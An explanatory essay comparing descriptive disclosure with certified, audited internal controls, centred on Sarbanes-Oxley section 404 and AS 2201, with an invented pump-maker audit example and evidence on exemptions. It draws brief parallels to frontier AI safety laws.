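# Certified internal controls versus descriptive disclosure in corporate regulation and frontier AI law

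## Describing a process, certifying it and having it audited

Some laws that aim to make companies manage a risk require them to publish an account of what they do about it, which is called descriptive disclosure. Others require executives to sign a statement that the company's safeguards work, and an outside auditor to test those safeguards. The best-known law of the second kind is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom. It covers only controls over financial reporting. Lawmakers have since used one approach or the other for supply chains, cybersecurity and online platforms, and from 2025 for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In all these fields, people disagree about whether the law changes how companies operate or only what they write.

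Take one safeguard, the backup copies that a company keeps of its data. The company could publish either of these sentences:

- "We test our backups."
- "Our backup control was effective on 31 December, and an auditor tested it."

The first sentence commits the company to very little. It would be true even if a technician had tried to restore only one file last spring and failed. It gives no frequency, pass mark or date, so a customer who later lost data would struggle to show that it was false. The second sentence commits the company to a result on a particular day, and a second party with its own records backs the claim.

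Even so, the second sentence covers only one day. US auditors follow *AS 2201* (2007) when they audit controls over accounts. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees those auditors. It requires an auditor who gives an opinion as of a date to have evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the year, and to warn readers that controls can deteriorate afterwards. The word "effective" also doesn't specify what the controls are effective at.

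### The terms

An internal control is a company procedure meant to prevent an error or harm, or to detect it in time. A rule that nobody may delete the last backup without a colleague's approval is a preventive control. An alarm that sounds when the nightly copy is missing is a detective control. A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and AS 2201 treats the two separately. A weekly test that checks only whether the backup file exists, and not whether anyone can restore it, has a design fault even if staff run it every week. A well-designed test that nobody ran in August failed in operation.

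The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) points out that controls over accounts are one part of internal control. A company can therefore pass its section 404 audit with poor backups if the accounts do not depend on them.

Criteria are the standards used to judge a control or a claim, and ideally someone other than the company sets them. For backups, a criterion might be that every customer record is restored within four hours. For financial reporting, the PCAOB based earlier auditing rules on a framework from COSO, a private initiative of several groups with an interest in internal control. AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same recognised framework as management, so that both apply the same criteria.

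Certification is a signed statement by a company's own executives or board that the company meets a requirement or that a control is effective. For example, a chief executive might sign the statement "I certify that our backup control was effective on 31 December". The signature gives the signer a personal reason to check the claim first, although it adds no evidence by itself.

An attestation is an independent auditor's report on a company's claim, or on the matter the claim is about. For example, an auditor might write, "We examined the chief executive's statement about backups, and in our opinion it is fair." Section 404 requires an attestation in addition to management's own assessment. However, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that smaller companies need only the assessment.

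Assurance is the confidence that an independent check gives. *Proposed ISAE 3000*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards that auditors in many countries use, recognised two levels, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, a limit that the PCAOB's *AS 1001*, an older US standard, attributed to the nature of audit evidence and of fraud. Limited assurance is lower and requires less work from the auditor. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states a conclusion in positive form, as IAS Plus explained in *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*, for example "In our opinion the backup control was effective." Limited assurance is usually expressed as a double negative, such as "Nothing we saw suggests that the backup control was ineffective", and a hurried reader could easily confuse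 the two.

### Five steps of obligation

Most ways a law can combine these elements fit one of five steps, and each step lets an outsider hold the company to more than the one before.

| Step | What the company must do | The backup example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | Publish what it does about the risk | "We test our backups." |
| 2. Describe and comply | Publish a description and then act on it | "We restore a backup every week." A missed week breaks the law. |
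| 3. Certify | Have executives or the board sign that it meets the requirement or that the control works | The chief executive signs that the weekly tests took place. |
| 4. Have compliance audited | Let an outsider check whether it did what the rule or its own document requires | An auditor reads the log and finds 50 tests in 52 weeks. |
| 5. Have effectiveness audited | Let an outsider judge whether the control does its job | An auditor restores a backup, compares the result with a standard and gives an opinion. |

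Older US safety rules fall at different points on this scale. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) compares several of them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires heavy users to study how chemicals move through their plants and to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to follow it. This is close to bare description, except that the plans are confidential.

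Federal food-safety rules stop at "describe and comply". A meat plant must identify where contamination could enter, set its own limits at those points, keep to them and record that it did. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) rule on hazardous chemicals also requires firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. According to Coglianese and Lazer, though, the firms audit themselves, so the rule falls short of a true fourth step.

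These steps do not always build on one another. The Massachusetts law requires an outside planner, authorised by the state, to approve each plan, but nobody has to follow the plan. A law can also require an executive's signature without requiring an audit, or the reverse. Who makes the statement, who checks it and what they check it against are therefore separate questions for each law.

### The company's own document or someone else's standard

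The last two steps differ more than they appear to in the table. An auditor of compliance can use a document the company wrote as the only standard. If the document promises weekly tests, the auditor counts the tests. This kind of audit is fairly cheap and leaves little to dispute, but the company has in effect chosen the standard it is judged by. A company that finds the weekly promise a nuisance can change "weekly" to "regularly", test less, and do better at the next audit.

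A company audited against outside criteria can keep all its own promises and still fail. But somebody has to write those criteria, and the auditor has to understand the subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation against relevant standards. It recommends that auditors do both, and adds that they need a meaningful set of standards to audit against. Its standards for evaluation include the company's own stated policies as well as regulation and industry practice, so a reader who hears that an AI company "passed an audit" would still need to know which of these the auditor used.

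The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversees, which is about as much supervision as any regulator provides. According to a 2002 GAO report that Coglianese and Lazer discuss, those inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its safety plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Inspectors who check only whether a plant follows its plan are likely to miss any hazard the plan omits, however often they visit. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. When the department looked closely at 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not finished analysing their hazards. The 47 made up less than 1 per cent of all plants, and the proportion may not hold for the rest.

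Third-party auditors can help when there are too few public inspectors, and a specialist who sees many similar plants may know more than an official who sees a few. But it also matters who pays the auditor. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a private certifier probably has some incentive to please the client with laxer enforcement. The regulator must then work out whether the company complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

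### Why regulators leave the content to the company

Despite these weaknesses, lawmakers often let companies write their own rules. Coglianese and Lazer call this practice management-based regulation. The law requires a company to plan for a public goal but leaves the content of the plan largely to the company. They compare it with two better-known methods. A regulator can prescribe the technology ("install this filter"), which suits an industry whose firms are similar and change slowly. Or it can prescribe the result ("emit no more than this much"), which works if it can measure the result at a tolerable cost.

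Management-based regulation is for cases in which the regulator can neither measure results in time nor prescribe the same actions for every firm. Laboratory results on meat may arrive after the meat has had to ship. No laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and the accidents to be prevented are rare. OSHA's chemical rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical firms to wastewater works, and no official could have written one set of instructions for all of them. The people who run a plant know how it might fail, so the law requires them to work on preventing failures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, take much the same approach.

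A regulator who knows too little to write the rules may also know too little to judge companies' plans. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to examine the company's side of this problem. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only after planning, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it will plan if E(M) is greater than C, and will carry out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

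Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force it to carry out whatever the planning turns up, and there is also a 10 per cent chance of finding a measure that helps only the public and costs the company $2 million. The sum becomes:

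E(M) = 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

A duty to follow one's own plan, with no check on the planning, rewards a company for not looking for problems and for leaving awkward discoveries out of the document. This weakness explains why a "describe and comply" law can produce vaguer descriptions than a law that requires only a description.

Planning alone can still do some good where the company's interests overlap with the public's. Some firms would save money by using fewer chemicals but have never checked, and requiring them to plan may be enough. Where neither planning nor carrying out the plan is in the company's interest, the regulator has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this situation is likely the most common.

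It is also difficult to decide how precise the law should be. Massachusetts requires "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives, a standard that an inspector can hardly apply without being arbitrary. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Such a list is much easier to check, but each added item takes away some of the freedom that justified the approach.

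### Changed documents and changed methods

A company that expands its backup policy from two pages to twenty has changed its documents, but not necessarily its method. Its method changes when it runs tests, applies safeguards or makes release decisions differently, for example by restoring a full copy every week and postponing a software launch because the restore failed. Longer documents sometimes come before better work, but they are poor evidence of it because a company can produce them without changing anything else. Three kinds of evidence could show a change in method.

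A record of the work lets an outsider check it by doing the work again. AS 2201 ranks an auditor's tests of a control by the evidence they usually yield, from asking staff (the least) through watching them and inspecting documents to re-performing the control (the most). Asking alone is never enough. By that ranking, a survey in which managers report that they now take a risk more seriously is weak evidence. Inspections can also yield weaker evidence than intended. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and in about half the visits the product line that the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

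Another kind of evidence is a decision that cost the company money, such as repairing a control, buying new equipment or holding back a shipment. In one Massachusetts survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported that they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, although the law did not require them to. The figure is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and "some" could mean one project.

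The last kind of evidence is a change in results, measured before and after the law and preferably against similar companies the law did not cover. That comparison is usually missing. Salmonella in American meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the food-safety rules took effect, but the figures do not control for anything else that changed in those years. Massachusetts firms cut their toxic emissions by 87 per cent between 1990 and 1999, though many other New England states without such a law also beat the national average. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA did not adopt its rule until 1992. Coglianese and Lazer themselves call such data a limited estimate. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that the approach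 can improve results, but probably not by enough or reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Results are least useful as evidence where the harm is rare and severe. A chemical plant with poor procedures may run for twenty years without an explosion. Financial auditors face an equivalent problem, and AS 2201 requires them to test a control directly rather than infer that it works because they found no errors. For a rare catastrophe, the evidence that a law changed anything therefore has to come mainly from records of the work and from decisions in which the company gave something up.

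## Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: how controls are assessed and audited

Section 404 places company accounts on the highest of the five steps, where an outside auditor judges whether the controls work. Congress passed the Act in response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals, in which the companies' auditor had approved seriously misstated accounts.

Enron, an energy trader, kept debts and losses off its balance sheet by moving them into partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. Arthur Andersen audited both companies and also earned large consulting fees from Enron. WorldCom's internal auditors found the false entries there. According to GAO, the corrected accounts and bankruptcies that followed hurt thousands of shareholders and employees.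 Senior executives were behind the false figures at both companies, and checks that might have stopped a dishonest clerk did little to stop the people in charge of those checks.

### The parts of the Act

Several provisions of the 2002 Act work together, and each one puts a duty on someone different.

| Provision | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify every annual and quarterly report, including their conclusions about controls |
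| Section 404(a) | Management | Assess the controls over financial reporting as of the end of each financial year |
| Section 404(b) | The outside auditor | Attest to and report on that assessment |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Sign a further certificate, with criminal penalties if they know it is false |
| Title I | The PCAOB | Set standards for auditors, inspect them and discipline them |

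Section 302, as enacted in *Public Law 107–204* (2002), requires the two officers to certify that they have read the report. They must also certify that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They accept responsibility for the internal controls, state that they evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and publish their conclusions. They must have told the auditors and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) about serious control problems and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

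The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" qualifies the statements about accuracy but not those about controls. A chief executive may honestly not know about a false entry in a subsidiary's books, but is much less likely to be honestly mistaken about whether they evaluated the controls last month.

Section 906 attaches criminal penalties to the officers' certification that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and twenty years. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the bonuses they received, and any profits they made on its shares, in the twelve months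 after the company first published the wrong figures.

The Act also made auditors more independent of the companies they audit. Audit firms may no longer sell their audit clients services such as designing financial information systems or running the internal audit (Cunningham 2025, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a House subcommittee). The audit committee, whose members must be independent directors, now oversees the auditor and resolves its disagreements with management. Because the company still pays the auditor, these rules reduce the auditor's incentive to please its client but don't remove it.

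The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) established it as a private nonprofit body with five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. Members may not share in the profits of an accounting firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, appoints the members and approves the board's rules and budget. Each year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. An audit firm that approves weak controls therefore risks having to explain its working papers to inspectors who do not depend on the client's fees.

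### Only the accounts

AS 2201 defines internal control over financial reporting, the only kind that section 404 covers, as a process supervised by the company's top executives that gives reasonable assurance that the published accounts are reliable. The process includes keeping accurate records, ensuring that management has authorised receipts and spending, and preventing or promptly detecting the theft or misuse of assets on a scale that would affect the accounts. The definition covers only the financial statements and their notes, not product safety, working conditions or the section of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results.

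The same limit applies to computer systems. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) states that managers need not evaluate technology controls that mainly serve the efficiency of operations. This limit is relevant to whether the law covers cybersecurity.

"Reasonable assurance" is also a legal term. It comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which had already required companies to keep adequate accounting controls, and means assurance that would "satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The SEC accepts that two careful companies may reach different judgments about what is reasonable. It does not expect perfection, because employees make mistakes, colleagues can collude and a senior manager can order someone to ignore a control.

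### Choosing the criteria and the controls

The yearly cycle begins with the choice of criteria. The SEC requires a suitable framework, and most discussion centres on the one published by COSO, which first appeared in 1992. It divides internal control into five components:

- The control environment is the conduct and structure set from the top, such as whether directors understand the accounts and question them.
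- Risk assessment is the company's work on what could make the accounts wrong.
- Control activities are the individual checks, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment.
- Information and communication means getting the right figures and instructions to the people who need them.
- Monitoring is checking that the other controls still work.

COSO does not list the controls that a company must have. The SEC notes that under COSO, and under the British Turnbull Report, which it also accepts, effectiveness is a subjective judgment about whether the five components are present and functioning. A Canadian framework that the SEC accepts uses twenty criteria instead. These frameworks alone would leave managers and auditors a great deal of discretion. Accounting rules narrow it by defining what counts as an error, so a control over sales or debts has fairly definite errors to prevent.

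Under AS 2201, the auditor decides which controls to test by working from the top down, starting with the financial statements and the controls that affect the whole company, such as the board's oversight and the process for closing the books. The auditor then identifies the significant accounts and considers what could go wrong in each. For example, the recorded amount that a company owes its suppliers may be incomplete because someone left out an invoice, or too high because someone recorded a delivery that never came. Finally, the auditor selects controls that sufficiently address such errors.

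Materiality, the size of error that would matter to an investor, limits this work. The auditor uses the same materiality for the controls as for the accounts, and can leave out a small subsidiary if no error there could reasonably be material. If two independent checks would each catch the same error, the auditor usually needs to test only one. The SEC gives managers similar freedom. For example, if one check at the end of the period adequately covers the risk of misstating interest expense, they need not identify any others for it.

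This selectiveness was partly a response to complaints. Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares began complying in 2004 under an earlier PCAOB standard, and the SEC received many requests for clearer guidance. In 2007 the SEC issued guidance for managers, and the PCAOB replaced its standard with AS 2201, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. Following the SEC's guidance is one way to satisfy the rules, but it is voluntary.

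### Documenting and testing

Management has to keep evidence for its conclusion, including a record of how the important controls work. The SEC doesn't prescribe a form for this record. A large company may have flowcharts and policy manuals, while a small one may rely partly on memos and emails that show how its managers supervise the books. Auditors can test the record, but it may be wrong, so they often carry out a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from its beginning to its place in the accounts. They use the same documents and software as the staff, and at each important point they ask people what they are supposed to do. A walkthrough can reveal that staff don't carry out a control described in the manual.

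It is usually enough to test whether a control's design would prevent or catch a material error if competent people followed it. For example, a small firm with two bookkeepers may be unable to assign ordering and paying to different people, but the owner's review of every payment may serve the same purpose.

Testing whether a control operates effectively takes more evidence, and the amount rises with the risk. Under the SEC's guidance, that risk depends on how likely the figure is to be materially wrong and how likely the control is to fail. A complicated estimate that depends on a manager's judgment, and that the manager could override, calls for direct tests by people who do not operate the control. For a routine, low-risk figure, management may rely on its ordinary monitoring, including self-assessments by staff. The SEC acknowledges that self-assessment by the person who operates the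 control is weaker evidence.

Under AS 2201, auditors may use work done by the company's own staff only if those people are both competent and objective, so they cannot use the work of an expert who has little objectivity. Auditors must also vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. If they test in September for a December year-end, they need further evidence about the months in between. Management must confirm in writing that it did not base its assessment on the auditor's tests, because otherwise the company's statement and the auditor's opinion would rest on the same work.

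Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some deviations, but the auditor has to work out what each one means. Concluding that a control has failed takes less evidence than concluding that it works.

### Grading a failure

When a test goes badly, the auditor and management must each decide how serious the problem is. AS 2201 has three grades:

- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow managers or employees, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements on a timely basis.
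- A significant deficiency is a deficiency, or several together, "less severe than a material weakness, yet important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that leaves "a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement" of the annual or interim accounts "will not be prevented or detected on a timely basis".

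A likelihood only has to be more than remote to count as a "reasonable possibility", and nobody has to state a percentage. The phrase draws on an older accounting rule with three levels of likelihood: remote, reasonably possible and probable.

The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely an error is to get through and how large it could be, not on whether one has happened. A company can therefore have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. Several lesser deficiencies that affect the same account can also add up to a material weakness. The auditor must consider whether other checks, called compensating controls, reduce the severity. These count only if they are precise enough to catch an error of material size.

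Some events are warning signs in themselves, including fraud of any size by senior managers, a correction of earlier accounts to fix a material error, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and poor oversight of the accounts by the audit committee.

The SEC's rules and AS 2201 do not allow anyone to call a company's controls effective if even one material weakness exists at the end of the year. A company with 200 sound controls and one material weakness must therefore report that its controls are ineffective overall.

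### Reporting and repair

Management publishes its conclusion in the annual report and must describe any material weakness. Although section 404(b) refers to management's assessment, an auditor working under AS 2201 gives a separate opinion on the controls themselves, rather than only judging whether management assessed them properly. If a material weakness exists, the auditor must give an adverse opinion, meaning that the controls were not effective. If management left the weakness out of its report, the auditor must say so and describe it. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor cannot give an opinion.

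Investors see only part of what the auditor finds. Auditors report significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee and smaller ones to management, but need not include either in their public report. They don't have to look for problems less severe than a material weakness, and AS 2201 tells them not to report that they found no such problems. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion even if its auditor has privately reported many lesser deficiencies. The SEC defends the focus on material weaknesses because it directs attention to the most important problems.

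An auditor can give an adverse opinion on a company's controls and still approve its accounts, after doing extra work on the figures and having errors corrected. Cunningham stresses that a company with effective controls can also publish accounts with material errors. He takes this as a reason to give the audit of controls less weight, but it could equally be a reason to keep the two opinions separate, since one concerns this year's figures and the other concerns the process that will produce next year's.

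Section 404 sets no deadline for repairing a weakness, though the 1977 law still requires adequate accounting controls. Section 404 pressures companies to make repairs mainly by requiring them to publish the weakness, and to publish it again the following year if it remains. The assessment concerns the last day of the year, so a company that finds a material weakness in March and repairs it by December may report effective controls, provided the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it. The company should still consider whether to disclose the repaired weakness.

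A company that misses the deadline for fixing a material weakness can describe its repairs in the annual report, but the auditor gives no opinion on that description. If it does not want to wait for the next annual audit, it can hire the auditor to report on whether the weakness still exists. The PCAOB's *AS 6115* governs these voluntary engagements.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a pump maker has revenue of $400 million and earns $40 million before tax. Investors hold $500 million of its shares. Its auditor sets materiality at $2 million, or 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, a common rule of thumb.

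The company buys $65 million of parts and supplies a year and records them directly as costs. Before anyone approves an invoice, a clerk is supposed to match it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of delivery. The design is sound because, if the clerk does this every time, the company will not record a cost for goods that never arrived. The head of the purchasing office has assessed the control and reported that it works.

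In early December the auditor picks 25 invoices and repeats the matching. Three have no delivery record, although the clerk approved them. The clerk explains that suppliers were pressing for payment. Staff trace the three orders and find that two were delivered and one was not.

One wrong invoice in 25 is 4 per cent. Applied to the year's purchases, that gives a possible error of:

0.04 × $65 million = $2.6 million

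The $2.6 million figure is rough, since a sample of 25 can easily misjudge the true rate. But the auditor only has to decide whether an error above $2 million is reasonably possible, and it plainly is. Even if all three deliveries had arrived, 12 per cent of the sampled invoices would still have escaped the check. At that rate, $7.8 million of purchases would go through unchecked, and the auditor would still have to ask what could go wrong with them.

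Management points to another control, a monthly review in which the finance director compares purchasing costs with the budget and investigates any gap above $300,000. But an error of $2.6 million spread evenly over the year comes to about $217,000 a month, which is too small to trigger an investigation. A threshold of $100,000 might have made the review a compensating control, but with the current threshold the company has a material weakness.

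On 20 December the company hires a second clerk to check the first. The auditor decides that eleven days is too short to show that this works, so it treats the weakness as still existing on 31 December. Management reports that its controls are ineffective and describes the problem. The auditor gives an adverse opinion on the controls, then checks far more invoices than usual and finds $1.1 million of charges for goods that never arrived. The company corrects the accounts before publishing them, and the auditor approves them. The controls are ineffective even though the actual error was smaller than the materiality level.

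In February the company installs software that releases a payment only if the order, delivery record and invoice agree. Only two managers can override it, and the finance director reviews every override each week. The auditor tests the software, checks who can alter it, and examines 25 overrides in the autumn without finding a failure. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a control that failed one time in ten would still pass all 25 checks about 7 per cent of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). These results and the other evidence satisfy the auditor, and at the next year-end both management and the auditor report that the controls are effective. If the software does not change, the auditor may be able to rely on this year's test of it in later years.

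The company has changed its method here, and not only its documents.

### Which companies need the audit

Management must assess internal controls at every public company, but most companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation, according to Cunningham. Congress exempted the smallest companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and added "emerging growth companies" in 2012 to encourage firms to sell shares to the public. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to companies with low revenue, such as biotechnology firms that spend years on a drug before selling anything. GAO sets out the resulting rules, which depend largely on public float, the market value of the shares that public investors hold.

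| Company | Auditor's attestation under 404(b) |
|---|---|
| Public float below $75 million | Exempt |
| Public float from $75 million to just under $700 million, revenue below $100 million | Exempt |
| Public float from $75 million to just under $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required |
| Public float of $700 million or more | Required |
| Emerging growth company: revenue below $1.235 billion and certain other conditions, for at most five years | Exempt |

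These thresholds remain in force, but in May 2026 the SEC proposed raising them sharply. According to *Less Is More?* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, only companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have reported to the SEC for at least five years would still need the attestation. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* gives the SEC's estimate that about 81 per cent of reporting companies would fall outside that group, though they account for only about 6.5 per cent of total public float. Their small share of the float is the best argument for the change, since most of investors' money would stay in companies whose controls are audited.

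Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objected to the proposal in a letter to the SEC. He argued that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make exemption the permanent default for any company that stays below the new threshold. He also doubted that Congress had given the SEC the authority to make so large a change. The law firm A&O Shearman reported in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) that the SEC expected to issue final rules on some of its main proposals in early 2027.

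Under the SEC's proposal, managers would still have to assess and report on their own controls, according to the accounting firm BDO in *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status and Extend Disclosure and Reporting Accommodations*. The invented pump maker, with a float of $500 million, needs an attestation today but would no longer need one. Its management would still have to declare any material weakness it knew of. But the head of purchasing had reported that the matching worked, and an auditor who gave an opinion only on the accounts might never have repeated the 25 checks.

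## What section 404 changed, what it missed and what it cost

The effect of section 404 is hard to isolate because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed so much else in the same few years. Audit committees became independent, chief executives began signing certificates, and inspectors started reading auditors' working papers. Any of these changes could explain better accounts after 2004. The most useful studies therefore compare companies that had to have their controls audited with similar companies that did not, or follow companies before and after they fixed a weakness in their controls.

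### What happened when companies repaired a control

Some of the best evidence that fixing a weak control changed how a company operates comes from research on inventory, the stock of parts and goods a company holds. In *Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting Affect a Firm's Operations?* (2015), Feng, Li, McVay and Skaife studied companies that had reported a material weakness in their inventory controls. They measured inventory turnover, the cost of the goods sold in a year divided by the average stock. A company that sells goods costing $100 million and holds an average of $25 million in stock has a turnover of four.

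Companies with a weakness in their controls had lower inventory turnover than companies with effective controls, and they wrote down stock more often. Companies that repaired the weakness saw turnover rise, along with sales, gross profit and operating cash flow. This is probably because managers order from the same stock records that feed the accounts, so when the records are wrong, the company buys too much of one thing and runs out of another. A company that corrects its stock records may also replace the warehouse manager or buy new software, so the repair may not account for the whole gain. Even so, the study measured results outside the accounts, which few evaluations of disclosure laws do.

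Bedard and Graham studied audits of companies with revenue of up to $1 billion in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011). Auditors had found about three-quarters of the deficiencies that remained unrepaired, mostly by testing controls. Managers also tended to grade problems as less severe than the auditors did. The count understates managers' share because it leaves out anything they found and fixed before the auditor arrived. Still, it suggests that the invented pump maker, whose head of purchasing vouched for a control that had failed, is a plausible case.

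The published reports do not show what managers would have concluded on their own, because each side knows what the other has found by the time the annual report comes out. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the SEC proposal that would exempt most companies from the audit, compares the conclusions of managers and auditors wherever both reported. It notes only two disagreements across all the companies and years in its data.

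### Companies that never face the audit

Exempt companies offer a partial answer, since their managers assess controls on their own. The table gives the SEC staff's figures. A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts, and the table counts only restatements that corrected a material error.

| Companies | Attestation | Reported ineffective controls, 2021–24 | Of those ineffective in 2024, share ineffective four years running | Restated the year's accounts, 2021–23 |
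|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public float of $700 million or more | Required | 5.2% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Float of $75 million to under $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required, except for emerging growth companies | 15.7% | 29.7% | 4.8%, without emerging growth companies |
| Other companies | Exempt | 41.8% | 69.1% | 5.4%, without emerging growth companies |

The fourth column bears most directly on laws that rely on publicity. More than two-thirds of the exempt companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024 had also done so in each of the three years before, compared with only one in nine among the largest companies. The exempt companies' controls stayed ineffective even though they had repeatedly told investors about the problem.

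These groups differ in more than exemption. Many exempt companies are tiny, and a firm with two people in its finance office may have no affordable way to separate their duties. Audited companies were sometimes slow to fix weaknesses too. Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Only 59 per cent corrected them within a year, and 30 per cent were still reporting the same weakness three years later.

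In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Iliev made a fairer comparison between companies just above the $75 million threshold, which had to comply from 2004, and those just below it, which could wait. Companies that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, so their managers were making less use of estimates that can shift profit between years. But their audit costs rose sharply, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

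His result covers section 404 as a whole, because companies below the threshold could put off management's assessment as well as the auditor's attestation. Companies can also act to stay below a threshold. The SEC cites research that found unusually many companies just under $75 million from 2003 to 2009, and a study of 1992 to 2018 that found companies stayed under such thresholds mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares. Companies that arrange their finances to avoid the attestation may differ in other ways from those that don't.

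*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines what small companies gained and lost from being exempt. Exempt companies worth less than $300 million saved an average of about $73,000 a year in audit fees, according to the SEC's summary. But the researchers estimated that some exempt companies reported effective controls when they probably had material weaknesses. These companies later earned less, and their share prices took longer to reflect the problem. The total estimated losses exceeded the fees saved. The study is limited because the researchers had to infer the unreported weaknesses from the companies' other characteristics.

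A more recent test found the opposite. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million from the internal control audit, and many of them dropped it. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, 2024) compared the exempted companies with companies that still needed the audit and found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers reported or in the quality of the accounts.

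This is the most serious evidence against the audit, because it concerns only the attestation and auditors who already had years of practice. But the companies had little revenue, so there was less in their accounts to get wrong. Their controls had also been audited until recently, and the SEC expects controls to decline only gradually after a company leaves the requirement. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

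### Warnings that came too late

In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Rice and Weber studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the wrong figures were in use, and that proportion fell over time. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money and clients of large audit firms were less likely to report one.

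Auditors have not done much better since. *The Effectiveness of the Auditor's Opinion on the Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting* (Radu and Zanella, 2023), which GAO describes, studied companies that later restated their accounts. In 34 per cent of cases, the auditor had given an adverse opinion on controls during the period of the wrong accounts or the year before. In the other 66 per cent, the auditor had given a favourable opinion and revised it after the problem became public. Cunningham quotes a stricter measure from the Center for Audit Quality. Between 2013 and 2022, only 8 to 26 per cent of control reports issued before a material restatement named the issue that caused it, compared with 50 to 60 per cent of those issued afterwards.

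These figures are poor, but they count only the failures. They leave out every company where an auditor found a weakness, staff fixed it before year-end, and the accounts were correct.

A rough calculation shows how much an adverse opinion still tells an investor. Take 1,000 of the largest companies. On the SEC's figures, about 52 report ineffective controls in a given year and about 16 will restate that year's accounts. If the 34 per cent rate applies to them, about 5 of those 16 had a warning and 11 did not:

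- With a warning: 5 of 52 companies restate, or about 10 per cent.
- Without one: 11 of 948 companies restate, or just over 1 per cent.

The calculation combines samples from different years, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Companies with a warning are several times as likely to restate as those without one, but nine out of ten companies with a warning never restate, and most restatements come from companies that had no warning. This may explain why the Center for Audit Quality, according to GAO, found that companies with material restatements more often had ineffective controls but concluded that reports of ineffective controls do not predict restatements.

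### Fraud and the quality of the audits

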